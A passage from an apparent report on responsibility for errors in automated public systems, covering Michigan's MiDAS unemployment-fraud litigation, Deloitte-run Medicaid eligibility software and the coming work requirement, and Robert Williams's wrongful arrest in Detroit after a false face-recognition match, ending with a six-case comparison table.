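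The evidence had changed the case by June 2023, when the Sixth Circuit found that none of the four remaining claimants had lost benefits they were still receiving. The agency had accused them of fraud after their benefits ended, sent them notices, and collected the money months or years later. No earlier ruling clearly forbade that sequence, so both officials were immune. The majority agreed that the program was hard to defend and that a computer should not judge a person's intent. But it refused to hold the officials responsible for undelivered letters and unanswered calls, because neither side had produced evidence linking the officials to those failures.

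Batchelder would have sent the case to a jury. In her view, the injury happened when the agency issued the finding, and the two officials were "masters of the entire MiDAS program". The majority's reasoning is consistent with the rule that officials answer only for their own conduct, but it separates the wording of a notice from its delivery. Claimants need both, because a notice that explains the right to appeal is worthless if it goes to an old address. The majority treated the two officials as responsible for the wording but no one as responsible for the delivery.

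Private vendors cannot claim qualified immunity, so the companies stayed in the case after the agency officials with authority over them had left it. FAST and CSG could have told a jury that the agency was to blame, even though no one from the agency was still a defendant. SAS had left the case by December 2020. In 2024, one contractor settled for $120,000 and another for $60,000, according to Gilman.

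### Suing the agency in the state's own courts

In September 2015, Grant Bauserman and other claimants sued the agency itself in Michigan's Court of Claims, which hears cases against the state, for violating the state constitution's guarantee of due process. Because they treated the agency as one body, they did not have to prove which official or vendor had caused each defect.

The claimants' first obstacle was a Michigan law that gave them six months from the event behind their claim to sue or give formal notice. The agency argued that the period began when it issued its fraud findings, and the state Court of Appeals agreed. Under that reading, the deadline would have passed for many people before they knew they had a claim. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the period began only when the agency took someone's money, which meant that two of the three named claimants had sued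 in time.

In *Cahoo*, the Sixth Circuit later took a similar view of when the loss occurred. The gap between the finding and the seizure had given claimants more time to sue in *Bauserman*, but here it helped the officials, because it meant that the agency had offered notice and an appeal before it took anything.

The second obstacle was that no statute allowed people to claim damages for this kind of violation. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held 4–3 that they could claim damages under the constitution itself, unless the constitution gives enforcement to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. The dissenters thought the legislature should decide whether to create such a remedy.

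The ruling did not establish how much each claimant had lost, and the agency settled. Gilman puts the settlement at $20 million, to reimburse people the agency wrongly accused. That is more than a hundred times what the two vendors paid in *Cahoo*, although *Bauserman* covered a class and *Cahoo* only a handful of people. A later class action, *Saunders*, concerned people who had to repay benefits before the agency resolved their appeals. The agency agreed to pay $55 million, and the settlement was still awaiting approval in April 2025.

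## American Medicaid eligibility: state rules, vendors' software and purchased data

Michigan also relies on software from Deloitte, a global consultancy, to help decide who receives Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans with low incomes or disabilities. At least 25 states have hired Deloitte to build or run such systems. When the software rejects people who qualify, Deloitte replies that the states own the software. From January 2027, most states must also check whether many Medicaid members work, which will bring more companies and records into the decision.

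### How the software reaches a decision

Congress sets the basic rules of Medicaid, and the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) fills in the details. Each state runs its own programme within those rules and employs the caseworkers. A handful of states also run their own eligibility software, but most hire a contractor. Accenture runs the systems in Iowa and Arizona, Optum runs Vermont's, and Conduent has contracts in Mississippi and New Jersey. Deloitte's contracts are worth at least $6 billion, far more than any rival's, according to KFF Health News' *Senators Press Deloitte, Other Contractors on Errors in Medicaid Eligibility Systems* (October 2025).

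The federal government pays 90 per cent of what a state spends on developing its eligibility system and 75 per cent of the cost of running it, but the state signs the contract and makes the decisions in its own name.

People can qualify for Medicaid in several ways, for example through low income, pregnancy or disability. The software must first find the right category, because the category determines which income formula applies. It then compares what the applicant reported with other records. Tolbert, Diana and colleagues (2026), in *An Early Look at Policy Decisions*, surveyed officials in the 42 states and the District of Columbia that must introduce the work requirement. Of these 43 programmes, 31 plan to use records from food or cash assistance, 25 plan to use the quarterly wage reports that employers file with the state, and 25 plan to use the Work Number, a payroll database run by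 Equifax.

Equifax is a data broker, a company that collects personal information and sells access to it. Employers create payroll records to pay their staff, so using them to decide benefits is a secondary use, as it was with the British travel data. Payroll records are much better evidence of income than flight bookings are of emigration. KFF Health News did not trace any of the denials described below to a broker's records, and there is little public evidence of how often those records are wrong.

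### Wrongful denials in Michigan and Texas

Marie Noon, a former bank manager in Michigan, has a rare inflammatory disease and takes eight medicines a day. In August 2025, after losing her private insurance, she applied for Freedom to Work, a Medicaid programme for disabled adults with jobs. The state refused her in September, saying she was not disabled and earned too much. KFF Health News' July 2026 investigation, *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled*, opens with her case. NPR's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* is a version of the same investigation, so it is not separate confirmation.

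Both reasons given for the refusal probably came from one mistake. For some disabled people, Medicaid should count only half of their earnings. Suppose the income limit is $2,500 a month and a disabled woman earns $4,000. The correct formula counts $2,000, so she qualifies. If the software does not register her disability, it counts the full $4,000 and rejects her, even if her payslips are complete and accurate.

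Anastassia Kolosova, a lawyer at Disability Rights Michigan who helped Noon, believes the state already had all the information it needed to recognise Noon's disability. Staff who answered Noon's calls did not know the programme. Noon paid hundreds of dollars for medicines and saw her doctor less often until the state approved her in January 2026. Kolosova's organisation hears of perhaps two or three Freedom to Work denials a month. That is too few to establish an error rate, though many people with the same problem would never reach a lawyer.

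Other disabled people in Michigan ended up in the wrong programme. In September 2024 Malcolm Kletke, a lobbyist for mental health providers, warned a senior health official that the state was automatically enrolling some of them in Plan First, which covers only services such as birth control and treatment for sexually transmitted infections. Michigan denied any problem with Plan First until KFF Health News produced Kletke's email. The state then acknowledged that it had asked Deloitte for a change. Since January 2025 the software has had to consider every other kind of coverage before it approves Plan First.

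The state says the purpose was "not to correct system errors". But if the software needed a new rule to make it check for fuller coverage first, it could previously approve the limited plan without that check. People who lost their treatment as a result would reasonably call that an error.

In Texas, Lilly Livingston, who has Down syndrome, was recovering from two major operations in 2023 when the state enrolled her in a programme limited to family planning and cancer screening. Texas admits the mistake but says her Medicaid coverage never lapsed. Terry Anstee, the lawyer who intervened for her, says it did. Neither Texas nor Deloitte has publicly explained the cause.

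*Medicaid for Millions in America Hinges on Deloitte-Run Systems Plagued by Errors* (Pradhan and Liss, 2024) had earlier used state audits and court documents to show more ordinary faults. The systems had produced faulty notices, sent paperwork to the wrong addresses and frozen for hours at a time. Florida's system had also wrongly cut off new mothers' coverage.

### "Owned by the states"

Deloitte told KFF Health News that the systems are "owned by the states and built to their unique specifications". Kenneth Smith, who leads its national human services division, had earlier said, "They're not Deloitte systems." The company also said it had found "no system anomalies causing routine denials of Medicaid for people with disabilities", and Michigan's health department said it was not aware of any "widespread or systemic issues" with disability cases in its system, Bridges. Neither statement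 rules out occasional wrongful denials. Deloitte and the state both declined to answer detailed questions about Noon.

Since 2006, Deloitte's contracts with Michigan have made the company responsible for developing, implementing, maintaining, operating and enhancing the state's Bridges system. When it bid for more work, Deloitte told the state that it "understands Bridges" and that its history there made it "the ideal vendor". This is consistent with the claim about ownership, because a state can own software that a company runs. But ownership does not determine who should notice that the software is rejecting disabled applicants. A company that operates a system and cites its knowledge of it when bidding for work has good reason to check for such rejections.

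Deloitte's position goes a step beyond Nissenbaum's "ownership without liability", because the company disclaims the ownership as well.

In Noon's case, Michigan was at fault if its specification left out a check for disability, and Deloitte was at fault if its programmers miscoded a correct specification. A caseworker may also have failed to enter the disability, although Kolosova objects that a system should not rely on individual caseworkers to catch such things. In the MiDAS litigation, sworn testimony about who had written the decision rules helped settle similar questions. Kolosova has not been able to get even a meeting with Michigan officials about the underlying problem.

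### Paying for corrections

A state usually changes its software through a change order. The state describes what it needs, the vendor estimates the price, and the vendor starts work once the state approves. Contracts often set aside millions of dollars for such work, but a large change can cost more than that. The vendor estimating the price is usually the only company that can do the work quickly.

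Corrections can be slow and expensive. A fault in Kentucky's Deloitte-run system that stopped people from applying online took 10 months and $522,455 to resolve. If the usual federal rates applied, Kentucky paid between about $52,000 and $131,000 of this, and federal taxpayers paid the rest. Under this arrangement, a vendor need not lose money when its system fails, and the state has less reason to dispute the bill than if it were paying in full. The delay harms the people who cannot get through. *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions* (Liss and Pradhan, 2024) also found this problem in other states.

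New laws also lead to change orders. In March 2025 Accenture estimated that adding work checks to Iowa's system would cost up to $7 million. By July, after Congress had passed a broader set of Medicaid changes, the estimate was about $20.3 million, according to KFF Health News' *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law*. The changes would cost at least $45.6 million across five states.

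### Why states keep their vendors

In 2010 Michigan's auditors found that the state could not "independently maintain and operate Bridges" because Deloitte had not passed on the necessary knowledge and skills. They also blamed state agencies for managing the project badly. The original contract grew from roughly $70 million to $124.1 million. Michigan says it is now fully able to run Bridges itself, but it has given Deloitte another contract, worth $197.4 million, that lasts until 2030.

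Old systems also become hard to replace. Wisconsin's dates from 1994 and was originally transferred from Florida. EconoTimes' *Senate Democrats Seek Medicaid IT Penalties Ahead of 2027 Work Rule* (2026) reports that the Medicaid and CHIP Payment and Access Commission, which advises Congress, has said that complex, interconnected systems can be costly to change and that requiring bidders to have Medicaid experience may keep out competitors. Officials told Tolbert and colleagues that they did not have time to seek new bids before the work requirement began and worried that many new products were untested.

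Some companies get Medicaid contracts more quickly through piggybacking, which usually means that a public body buys through a contract another public body has already awarded. *How Shaq's Company Piggybacked Onto a $16M Medicaid Contract* (Liss, December 2026) reports on one such company, linked to the former basketball player Shaquille O'Neal. Piggybacking saves time, but the second buyer relies on checks that someone else made for a different project.

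The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research institute, warns in *Assessing the Medicaid Work Requirement Vendor Landscape* that relying on a single vendor can raise costs, reduce a state's control and make it harder to hold the vendor to account. Hiring several companies lets a state replace one part of the system at a time, but only if it has enough skilled staff to manage them. It also gives each party more opportunities to attribute a fault to another.

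### A court ruling and a Senate inquiry

Tennessee Medicaid members brought a class action in 2020, arguing that the state's Deloitte-built system "does not reliably test for eligibility" in several disability categories. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Tennessee had violated federal law and the US Constitution. The plaintiffs had not sued Deloitte, whose Tennessee contract is worth $1.12 billion over a decade.

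The Tennessee ruling held the state responsible for the result, whoever had caused it. This helped people who needed health coverage, because only the state could grant it. The claimants in *Bauserman* had gained a similar advantage by suing Michigan's unemployment agency as a single body. But the Tennessee ruling did not decide whether Deloitte had done its work properly, and the state would have to decide whether to seek a contribution from the company.

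On 10 October 2025, Senators Ron Wyden, Elizabeth Warren, Raphael Warnock and Bernie Sanders wrote to four vendors: Deloitte, General Dynamics Information Technology, Gainwell Technologies and Conduent. They asked whether the companies earned more by removing people from Medicaid and whether they paid a penalty for wrongful terminations. In the letter to Deloitte, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2025), the senators wrote that building systems through which people can get their benefits was "Deloitte's responsibility".

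On 20 October 2026, Wyden, Warren and Warnock issued an interim report that also covered a fifth company, Maximus. Deloitte had told them that its pay did not depend on removing people from Medicaid and that government officials made the eligibility decisions. Conduent said it generally earned less when enrolment fell. Maximus said it did not build or run the core systems in question. According to EconoTimes, none of the five companies supplied the contracts the senators had requested, so the senators could not check these answers against the contract terms. They also considered the companies' descriptions of their accuracy checks inadequate.

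The answers about pay are plausible, but a vendor that gains nothing from a wrongful denial may still have little financial reason to prevent one. The senators therefore recommended penalties for system failures that end people's coverage, free repairs, independent audits and regular reports on errors. They wrote, "Administrative errors in this line of work are not like errors in other fields" (Liss and Pradhan, 2026, *Democrats Demand Tougher Standards for Companies Running Medicaid Systems*). None of the recommendations is in force, and the companies faced no consequences for withholding the contracts.

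### Federal discounts for the work requirement

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Donald Trump signed in July 2025, requires many adults on Medicaid to work, study or volunteer, usually for 80 hours a month. People can also comply by studying at least half-time or by earning $580 a month, which equals 80 hours at the federal minimum wage. Parents of children under 14 and people who are "medically frail" are among those exempt. In an early projection, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that 18.5 million people would be subject to the rule. The office expects the rule to leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034.

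CMS announced in January 2026 that vendors had promised to help states at reduced prices, and *Pledges from Medicaid Technology Companies to Support Community Engagement Implementation* (2026) lists the offers. Deloitte pledged to make the core changes for a fixed fee of $2 million per state, with a $1 million credit for later federal changes. Optum offered a free software licence until 2028. Gainwell asked for $2 million, plus $50 a year for each member its product has to verify, so its income would rise with the number of people whom other records could not verify.

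The states' savings are hard to determine. Before the announcement, Deloitte quoted Wisconsin nearly $6 million for two work-requirement changes, and the state would not say whether it now pays less. Illinois confirmed the $2 million fee, but Deloitte's estimate for a wider set of changes there was at least $12 million. Vermont could not use Optum's discounted product without moving to a new system.

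CMS helped arrange these offers and pays most of the bills, but it warns on its list that it has not determined whether the products meet federal requirements. Each state has to check for itself, often with help from the company selling the product.

### Which records each party must supply

The work requirement adds several kinds of evidence to an application. The table lists gaps reported by the state officials whom Tolbert and colleagues questioned and gaps found in CBPP's review of the vendors' products.

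| Party | What it supplies | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant or member | Hours of work, study or volunteering, and any exemption | Most volunteering appears in no database |
| State agencies | Quarterly wages, unemployment benefits and food aid records | Wage records arrive late |
| Equifax, payroll companies and gig platforms | Recent pay, in some cases only with the person's consent | States must pay for access and build the connections |
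| Medicaid insurers and state claims files | Diagnoses and treatments that suggest medical frailty | New applicants have no Medicaid claims |
| CMS | Definitions and rules on acceptable proof | States had to start work before the rules came out |
| Software vendors | Rules that turn the records into a decision | Most had shown no specific design for automatic renewals |

Quarterly wage records are poorly suited to a monthly income test. Suppose a woman earns nothing in October and November and $1,500 in December, then applies for Medicaid in January. Her state looks at the month before she applied, so her December pay meets the $580 minimum. But the wage record, once it arrives, shows only a total of $1,500 for the quarter. If the software divided this evenly, as MiDAS did with quarterly wages, it would calculate her income as $500 a month and reject her. Recent payroll data would prevent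 this mistake, which is one reason for states to buy it.

Vendors also differ in what they send the state. Some send information, such as a person's income, and let the state's system apply the rule. Others offer to tell the state whether the person has complied. This leaves the state with less work, but it puts the caseworker in much the same position as HMRC staff who received the Home Office's matches without the travel records behind them. The caseworker may not know whether a refusal is based on a payroll record, a missing document or the vendor's own rule.

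Deloitte is offering its existing customers a "verification hub" that draws on several data sources, with free installation in the first year and discounted data subscriptions. A mistake could start with an employer, pass through a broker and Deloitte's hub, and reach the caseworker as a single result. CBPP advises states to agree with their vendors on where the data comes from and who has to provide access to it. States and vendors would also need to agree on who corrects a record when a member says it is wrong.

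### What officials expect to go wrong

Officials in eight states estimated that existing data could confirm compliance or an exemption for 60 to 80 per cent of current members subject to the rule. If that range held for all 18.5 million people in the early projection, 3.7 million to 7.4 million would have to provide other proof. Because nearly two-thirds of adults on Medicaid already work, many of those who fail to provide proof will be people the law meant to keep covered.

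The barrier officials named most often was a lack of time to add new data sources, which 29 of the 43 programmes reported, while 27 mentioned the continuing cost. CMS published its detailed rule on 1 June 2026, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden Slams Trump Plan for Medicaid Paperwork Requirements* (2026). States that planned to start in January had to notify members by the end of August, so they had three months to adjust software they had already begun to change based on their best guess of the rule's requirements. Six states plan to use AI to help process documents, match records or support caseworkers.

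Georgia has run a similar requirement for a smaller programme, using an eligibility system that Deloitte built. Nearly 110,000 people had applied by May 2025, but only 9,157 were enrolled that August. The low enrolment is not a measure of error, because some applicants would not have qualified under any system. The programme had cost $109 million, of which only $34 million went on health benefits.

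States also expect to save money. Wisconsin estimates that about 63,000 people could lose coverage, which would save $532.6 million in a year. A person who loses coverage because of a software fault adds just as much to this saving as one who does not qualify. The senators' report did not estimate how many people would lose coverage through vendors' errors, and without regular error reports a state could mistake those losses for success.

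### Nebraska's early start and the grace period

Nebraska began enforcing the requirement on 1 May 2026, eight months before the national deadline. Its early results support the warnings about proof. In November, Galewitz (2026) reported in *It’s the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* that people were losing coverage because of paperwork, not because they were out of work. Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) reports that one cancer patient learned he had lost his coverage. The law exempts people with "serious or complex" medical conditions, but the exemption helps only if the state recognises that it applies.

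Landi (2026) reported in *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months* that on 13 November CMS gave states the option to delay enforcement. Until 30 June 2027, states that accept can test and improve their systems without denying or ending coverage for otherwise eligible people who do not meet the work requirement. At the end of November, many members still did not know when the requirement would apply to them, according to PBS News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over timing of new work requirements* (2026).

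The grace period would not have helped Noon, whose application failed because of an older part of the system. From 31 December 2026, states must also check the eligibility of millions of adults every six months, which doubles the number of checks in which the same software could put someone in the wrong category.

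## A wrongful arrest in Detroit: from shop video to a face match

A Medicaid caseworker may receive a vendor's verdict on someone without the records behind it. Detroit detectives were in a similar position in March 2019, when the Michigan State Police sent them the name of a man who resembled a shoplifter. On 9 January 2020 Detroit officers arrested that man, Robert Williams, on his driveway in front of his wife and two small daughters. He spent about 30 hours in custody for a theft he had not committed. The American Civil Liberties Union, which helped to represent him, describes this in its case summary, *Williams v. City of Detroit*, as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to follow a false face match. His lawsuit produced sworn testimony about what each organisation knew when it passed the case on, and was settled in 2024.

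### From the shop to the state police

On 2 October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. During his two minutes in the store, the cameras filmed him from above, with his face in shadow. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) gives the fullest account of what followed. It presents Williams's side, though testimony and police officials' statements support much of it. According to the complaint, a salesperson had talked to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but detectives took no statement from anyone who had been in the store.

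Shinola reported the theft to a university police force, which handed the case to the Detroit police the next day. The store's private security contractor supplied five videos and three still images. Nothing more happened for five months, until a detective requested a face search on 8 March 2019 as his first step in the investigation. Detroit had no policy on such searches at the time. Its intelligence unit had its own face recognition software but forwarded the stills to the state police. Officials later gave conflicting reasons for this.

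Jennifer Coulson, a state police examiner, chose one still and cropped out the other people in it. She ran it through a system from DataWorks Plus, a South Carolina company whose software runs algorithms made by other companies. Michigan's version used a recent algorithm from Rank One Computing and a much older one from NEC. Both searched about 49 million photographs, including mugshots and photographs from current and expired driving licences. According to The Perpetual Line-Up, a study of police face recognition, the licence photographs came from the Michigan Department of State. The system also sent the image to the FBI, which searched its own collection.

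The search for one shoplifter therefore involved city, state and federal police, a licensing department and three technology companies. As with the British travel records, the people in the photographs had supplied them for another purpose. Williams's photograph was an accurate record of what he looked like.

### How a face search works

*Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (King, 2023) explained the process for the court. Williams's lawyers hired King, a computer scientist who once managed face recognition research for American intelligence agencies.

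The algorithm finds the face in the image and converts it into a template, a mathematical description of its features. It compares this template with those of all the stored photographs and gives each photograph a similarity score. The operator sees a list of candidates, ranked from highest score to lowest. Some systems show only candidates whose scores pass a threshold. Michigan's appears to have had no effective threshold, and each of its two algorithms returned either 243 candidates or none.

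Nobody knew whether the collection included a photograph of the thief. Even if it had one and the algorithm found it, 242 of the 243 candidates were the wrong people. If it had none, all 243 were wrong, and the list would have looked much the same to the operator.

A larger collection also contains more lookalikes. If an algorithm wrongly matched only one stranger's photograph in a million, a search of 49 million photographs would still produce about 49 false matches.

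A poor image makes such mistakes more likely. King estimated that the thief's eyes were only 17 to 20 pixels apart in the still. Vendors had told him that the risk of a false match rises significantly below 35 pixels. An algorithm that needs a larger image has to estimate the missing pixels from their neighbours. The best algorithms have achieved 99.99 per cent accuracy in government tests, but under ideal conditions and with mugshots. The same testing programme found that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Williams is Black, as the thief appeared to be, and King's own research linked darker skin to more false matches without establishing the full cause.

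### What the state police knew

| Search | Result |
|---|---|
| Rank One algorithm | Williams's expired licence photograph was ninth of 243; his current one was not on the list |
| NEC algorithm | Neither photograph was among the 243 |
| FBI system | No candidates |

The FBI's result is weak evidence about Williams, because its system may have been unable to use such a poor image. The absence of his current licence photograph is stronger evidence, because both licence photographs were of good quality and the newer one should also have appeared if he had been the thief. King considered the omission an obvious sign that the match was doubtful.

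In the *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), Coulson said she had known that the NEC list did not include Williams and had done "nothing" with that information. No protocol required her to do anything. She had not checked whether the licence was current. She also ignored the similarity scores directly below the photographs because she relied on comparing facial features herself.

Her form listed 13 features, and King found that she had noted an obstruction for all but five. She recorded the image quality as "poor". Even so, she thought the eyes, nose, mouth, cheeks and facial hair were consistent with Williams's, and made him the investigative lead.

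A second person had to approve the lead, so Coulson emailed her report to her supervisor's supervisor, who approved it four minutes later. The reviewer received the two photographs but not the evidence against the match, which was in the lists of candidates and the notes on obstructed features. She could judge only whether the two men looked alike, and they were likely to, because an algorithm had picked one for his resemblance to the other.

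Detroit received the same short report. The Michigan State Police's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that investigators get only lead reports. Detroit's detectives were therefore beyond the accountability horizon and could not see that one algorithm had not returned Williams as a match. They could have asked, but Coulson testified that nobody from the department contacted her about the lead.

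### "An investigative lead only"

The report carried a warning in capital letters: "IT IS AN INVESTIGATIVE LEAD ONLY AND IS NOT PROBABLE CAUSE TO ARREST." According to the warning, police needed to investigate further to establish probable cause, the reasonable basis that American law requires for an arrest.

This gave the detective correct instructions, but it also allowed the state police to send out a weak match without having to defend it. In her deposition, Coulson objected when a lawyer said that the search had "identified" Williams. She said her job was to find a "viable candidate" for the police agency to look into further. In her account, Detroit was responsible for deciding whether Williams was the thief.

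Donald Bussa, a Detroit detective, took over the case in May 2019. According to the complaint, he did not check where Williams had been during the theft, when Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit. Shinola did not want its employees to appear in court, so Bussa arranged a photo line-up for Katherine Johnston, who worked for the security contractor. She had seen the thief only in the video.

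Bussa included Williams's current licence photograph in a set of six pictures. Neither algorithm had listed that photograph among the 243 it ranked as most similar to the thief. Another detective told Johnston that there was already a face recognition match. Johnston compared the six pictures with a still from the video while both detectives stood nearby, and chose Williams.

The line-up mostly repeated the search, though it looked like independent confirmation. Johnston was comparing a face from the video with that of a man the state police had chosen because the two looked alike. King pointed out that Johnston knew no more about the thief than Coulson did. If detectives could not treat a trained examiner's opinion as an identification, they had even less reason to trust Johnston's.

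Even a real eyewitness might not have solved the problem. *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) explains why in the case of Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police also wrongly arrested. When an algorithm finds the suspect's lookalike in a huge collection of photographs and an officer picks the other five photographs in the lineup by hand, the lookalike will usually resemble the suspect more than the other five do. A witness who remembers the criminal well may therefore choose the wrong person.

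### How the warning disappeared

On the day of the line-up, Bussa wrote a request for an arrest warrant. It cited two weak and closely related pieces of evidence: face recognition had "come back with a hit", and Johnston had picked out Williams. It did not mention the warning, the poor image or the expired licence. It also left out that Johnston had not witnessed the theft, as a senior Detroit police official later acknowledged.

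The remaining checks depended on the warrant request. No supervisor from Bussa's chain of command was in the office, so a sergeant from the timekeeping department, who had no investigative experience, signed it. The county prosecutor's office approved it more than three weeks later, and a magistrate then issued the warrant. According to the complaint, Bussa did not give the video to the prosecutor's office or the magistrate. They could have asked for it, but the request did not state that the identification rested entirely on the video.

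In September 2019, less than a month after the magistrate's decision, Detroit restricted face searches to investigations of violent crime and home invasion, but it did not review existing warrants. The officers who went to Williams's home in January were acting on a search that the new policy would not have allowed.

Williams himself finally exposed the mistake during questioning, when he held the picture of the thief up to his own face and the officers realised he was not the man in it. They said they had no authority to release him, and he waited about eight more hours. The prosecutor's office dropped the charge two weeks later but kept the right to bring it again.

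At least eight people handled the match before the arrest, counting the examiner, her reviewer, Detroit's intelligence analyst, the detective, Johnston, the sergeant, a prosecutor and the magistrate. Most saw less of the evidence than Coulson did. Adding reviewers could not make the decision safer when each had to rely on the previous one's summary.

### Whether human error explains the arrests

Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, blamed the detective. At a public meeting in July 2020 he called the case "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". He had said that the software would misidentify people about 96 per cent of the time if police used it alone, and he argued that a competent detective would have treated the result as a lead.

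The vendor, DataWorks Plus, could make a similar argument, because it warned in its bid for Detroit's business that some images might be "unsearchable" without enough correction for angle and lighting. PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* reported that the company could not immediately be reached for comment when the case became public.

Even Williams's expert, King, agreed with part of this defence, writing that the software "did what it was configured to do", which was to find people who looked somewhat like the thief. The arrest also required a misleading warrant request and a line-up shown to someone who was not a witness, and no algorithm was responsible for either.

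But somebody had decided how to configure the software. King noted that commercial systems usually have a filter that can reject poor images, and that customers can sometimes turn it off. He thought one should have been in use. With a strict filter or threshold, Coulson might have received no candidates, as happened with the FBI's system. King did not establish whether the state police or DataWorks Plus had chosen the settings. Whoever chose them did so long before Bussa joined the case, and Craig's criticism of the detective does not cover that decision.

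Two other Detroit arrests help test the explanation. In July 2019 police arrested Michael Oliver after a face match and a photo line-up in another of Bussa's cases. Oliver's arms were covered in tattoos, while the man in the video had none. He spent three days in custody. Together with the Williams case, Oliver's arrest suggests that one detective was the problem.

Woodruff's case does not fit that pattern. A different officer led the carjacking investigation, which again relied on a face match followed by a line-up. Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police arrested her. The officer realised the mistake as soon as she saw Woodruff in custody. Craig and his deputy, James White, had said that the September 2019 policy would have prevented Williams's arrest. It did not prevent Woodruff's because it allowed searches for violent crimes and did not stop detectives from building a line-up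 around a match. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* identifies this kind of line-up as the common factor in all the known Detroit cases.

The police are therefore right that people made the decisive mistakes, but one careless detective did not make them all. According to the complaint, Bussa had no training as a detective, and colleagues did not correct him even when they thought his methods improper. This puts him partly in a moral crumple zone, though he had far more control than the caseworkers in earlier cases because he chose the witness and decided what to tell the magistrate.

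Detroit's defence in court also suggested that the state police shared responsibility. The city's lawyer had Coulson confirm that she had judged the image suitable for a search and that her reviewer had agreed with the lead. The state police could answer that they had told Detroit in their report not to rely on the lead.

### The 2024 settlement

Williams sued Bussa, the city and its police chief, but not the state police, the technology companies or the security contractor. Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000, according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024). The city's chief lawyer had said in 2020 that the city would concede liability, but the settlement contains no such admission.

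The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) contains the new rules, which assign most steps to particular officers.

| Step | Who must decide or sign | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Running a search | An examiner in the intelligence unit | Reject unsuitable images and crimes that are not serious enough |
| Issuing a lead | Two examiners and a unit supervisor | List the image's defects and the dates of the person's other photographs |
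| Holding a photo line-up | A supervisor | Have reliable evidence besides the match, and use only witnesses who saw the suspect in person |
| Making an arrest or requesting a warrant | The investigator's commander and the head of Investigative Operations | Have further independent evidence besides the match and the line-up |
| Informing the prosecutor | The investigator | Hand over the reports on the search if charges follow |

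The officer who shows the photographs must not know which person is the suspect, and nobody may tell the witness about a face match. Breaking the face recognition policy is major misconduct, and the stated penalty is dismissal. The department must also audit its arrests and warrants based on face searches since 2017 and notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

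These rules would have stopped the Williams case at several points. They also nearly provide the named overseers that Thompson recommends, because one officer has primary responsibility for running the whole face recognition programme and a single supervisor answers for the decision to hold a line-up.

Other steps still have several signatories, with three people approving a lead and two commanders approving an arrest, so each could assume that another has looked closely. Robodebt showed that two senior signatures can be a weak safeguard. Detroit's form reduces this risk because the investigator must mark what other evidence supports the arrest, such as a DNA match, fingerprints or witness statements. A commander who signs it approves a specific claim that someone can check later.

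The agreement's main gap is that it binds only the Detroit police, so the state police may still send a lead without disclosing that a second algorithm missed the person. It also requires nothing of DataWorks Plus, the companies behind the algorithms, or the prosecutors who approve warrants. Even Detroit's own reports do not have to include a match's rank or score. In December 2024, the ACLU knew of no other police department that had adopted equivalent protections.

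### Arrests that nobody connects to a search

In May 2023 King counted five documented wrongful arrests in the United States after false face matches, all of Black men. Woodruff's arrest, which the ACLU of Michigan learned of that August, brought the number to at least six. Besides the Detroit cases, people had sued in New Jersey and Georgia.

These figures are out of date, and they were a minimum even when they were current. The ACLU's brief cites an October 2024 investigation by the Washington Post, which obtained records from police departments in 15 states. The records covered more than 1,000 criminal investigations that had used face recognition. Police routinely failed to tell defendants that they had used it. Williams learned of the match only because officers turned over the lead report while questioning him. Someone who never learns of the search may blame a mistaken witness, and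 has no reason to ask what the examiner, the state database or the vendor contributed.

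## What the government cases share and how far each party is responsible

Robert Williams's lawsuit established who had handled his case in Detroit, and inquiries, audits and other lawsuits did the same for most of the earlier cases. These findings make it possible to compare all six cases and ask how far each party is responsible when so many contributed.

### The six cases side by side

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefit | British child benefit | Michigan unemployment (MiDAS) | Medicaid eligibility | Detroit arrest |
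|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held the data | Australian Taxation Office | Tax service | Home Office | The agency, from employers' reports | States, employers, Equifax | State licensing department |
| Set the rule | Human Services | Social Affairs and the tax service | HMRC | The agency | Congress, CMS and the states | State police; Detroit had no policy |
| Built or ran the system | Human Services | Tax service | Home Office (matching), HMRC (enquiries) | FAST, with CSG managing the project | Deloitte and other vendors | DataWorks Plus, Rank One, NEC, state police |
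| Could have stopped it | Department heads, Cabinet | Tax service, ministers, parliament, highest administrative court | HMRC, Home Office | The agency's directors | States and their vendors | Everyone who approved the match or the warrant |
| First knew of the weakness | Social Services' lawyers, 2014 | Council of State, 2004 | Home Office and HMRC, before the rollout | CSG, which advised human review | Tennessee claimants, who sued in 2020 | State police examiner, 2019 |
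| How long it ran | 2015–2019 | 2009–2019 | August–October 2025, after a 2024 pilot | 2013–2015 | Still running | 10 months from match to arrest |
| Who paid | Australian government, over A$2.4 billion | Dutch government, nearly €12 billion budgeted | HMRC, £3,200 by April 2026, besides arrears | Michigan, $20 million in one settlement; two vendors, $180,000 | Patients and taxpayers | Detroit, $300,000 |
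| Known punishments | None; corruption findings against two retired officials | Cabinet resigned; tax service fined €6.45 million | None | None | None | None |

In four of the six cases, the deployer went ahead despite a warning or a milder option: the legal objection to Robodebt, the State Advocate's advice in the Netherlands, the known limits of travel data at HMRC, and CSG's call for human review in Michigan. The accountability horizon mattered in Detroit and partly at HMRC, but it explains less than one might expect because most deployers already knew enough to stop.

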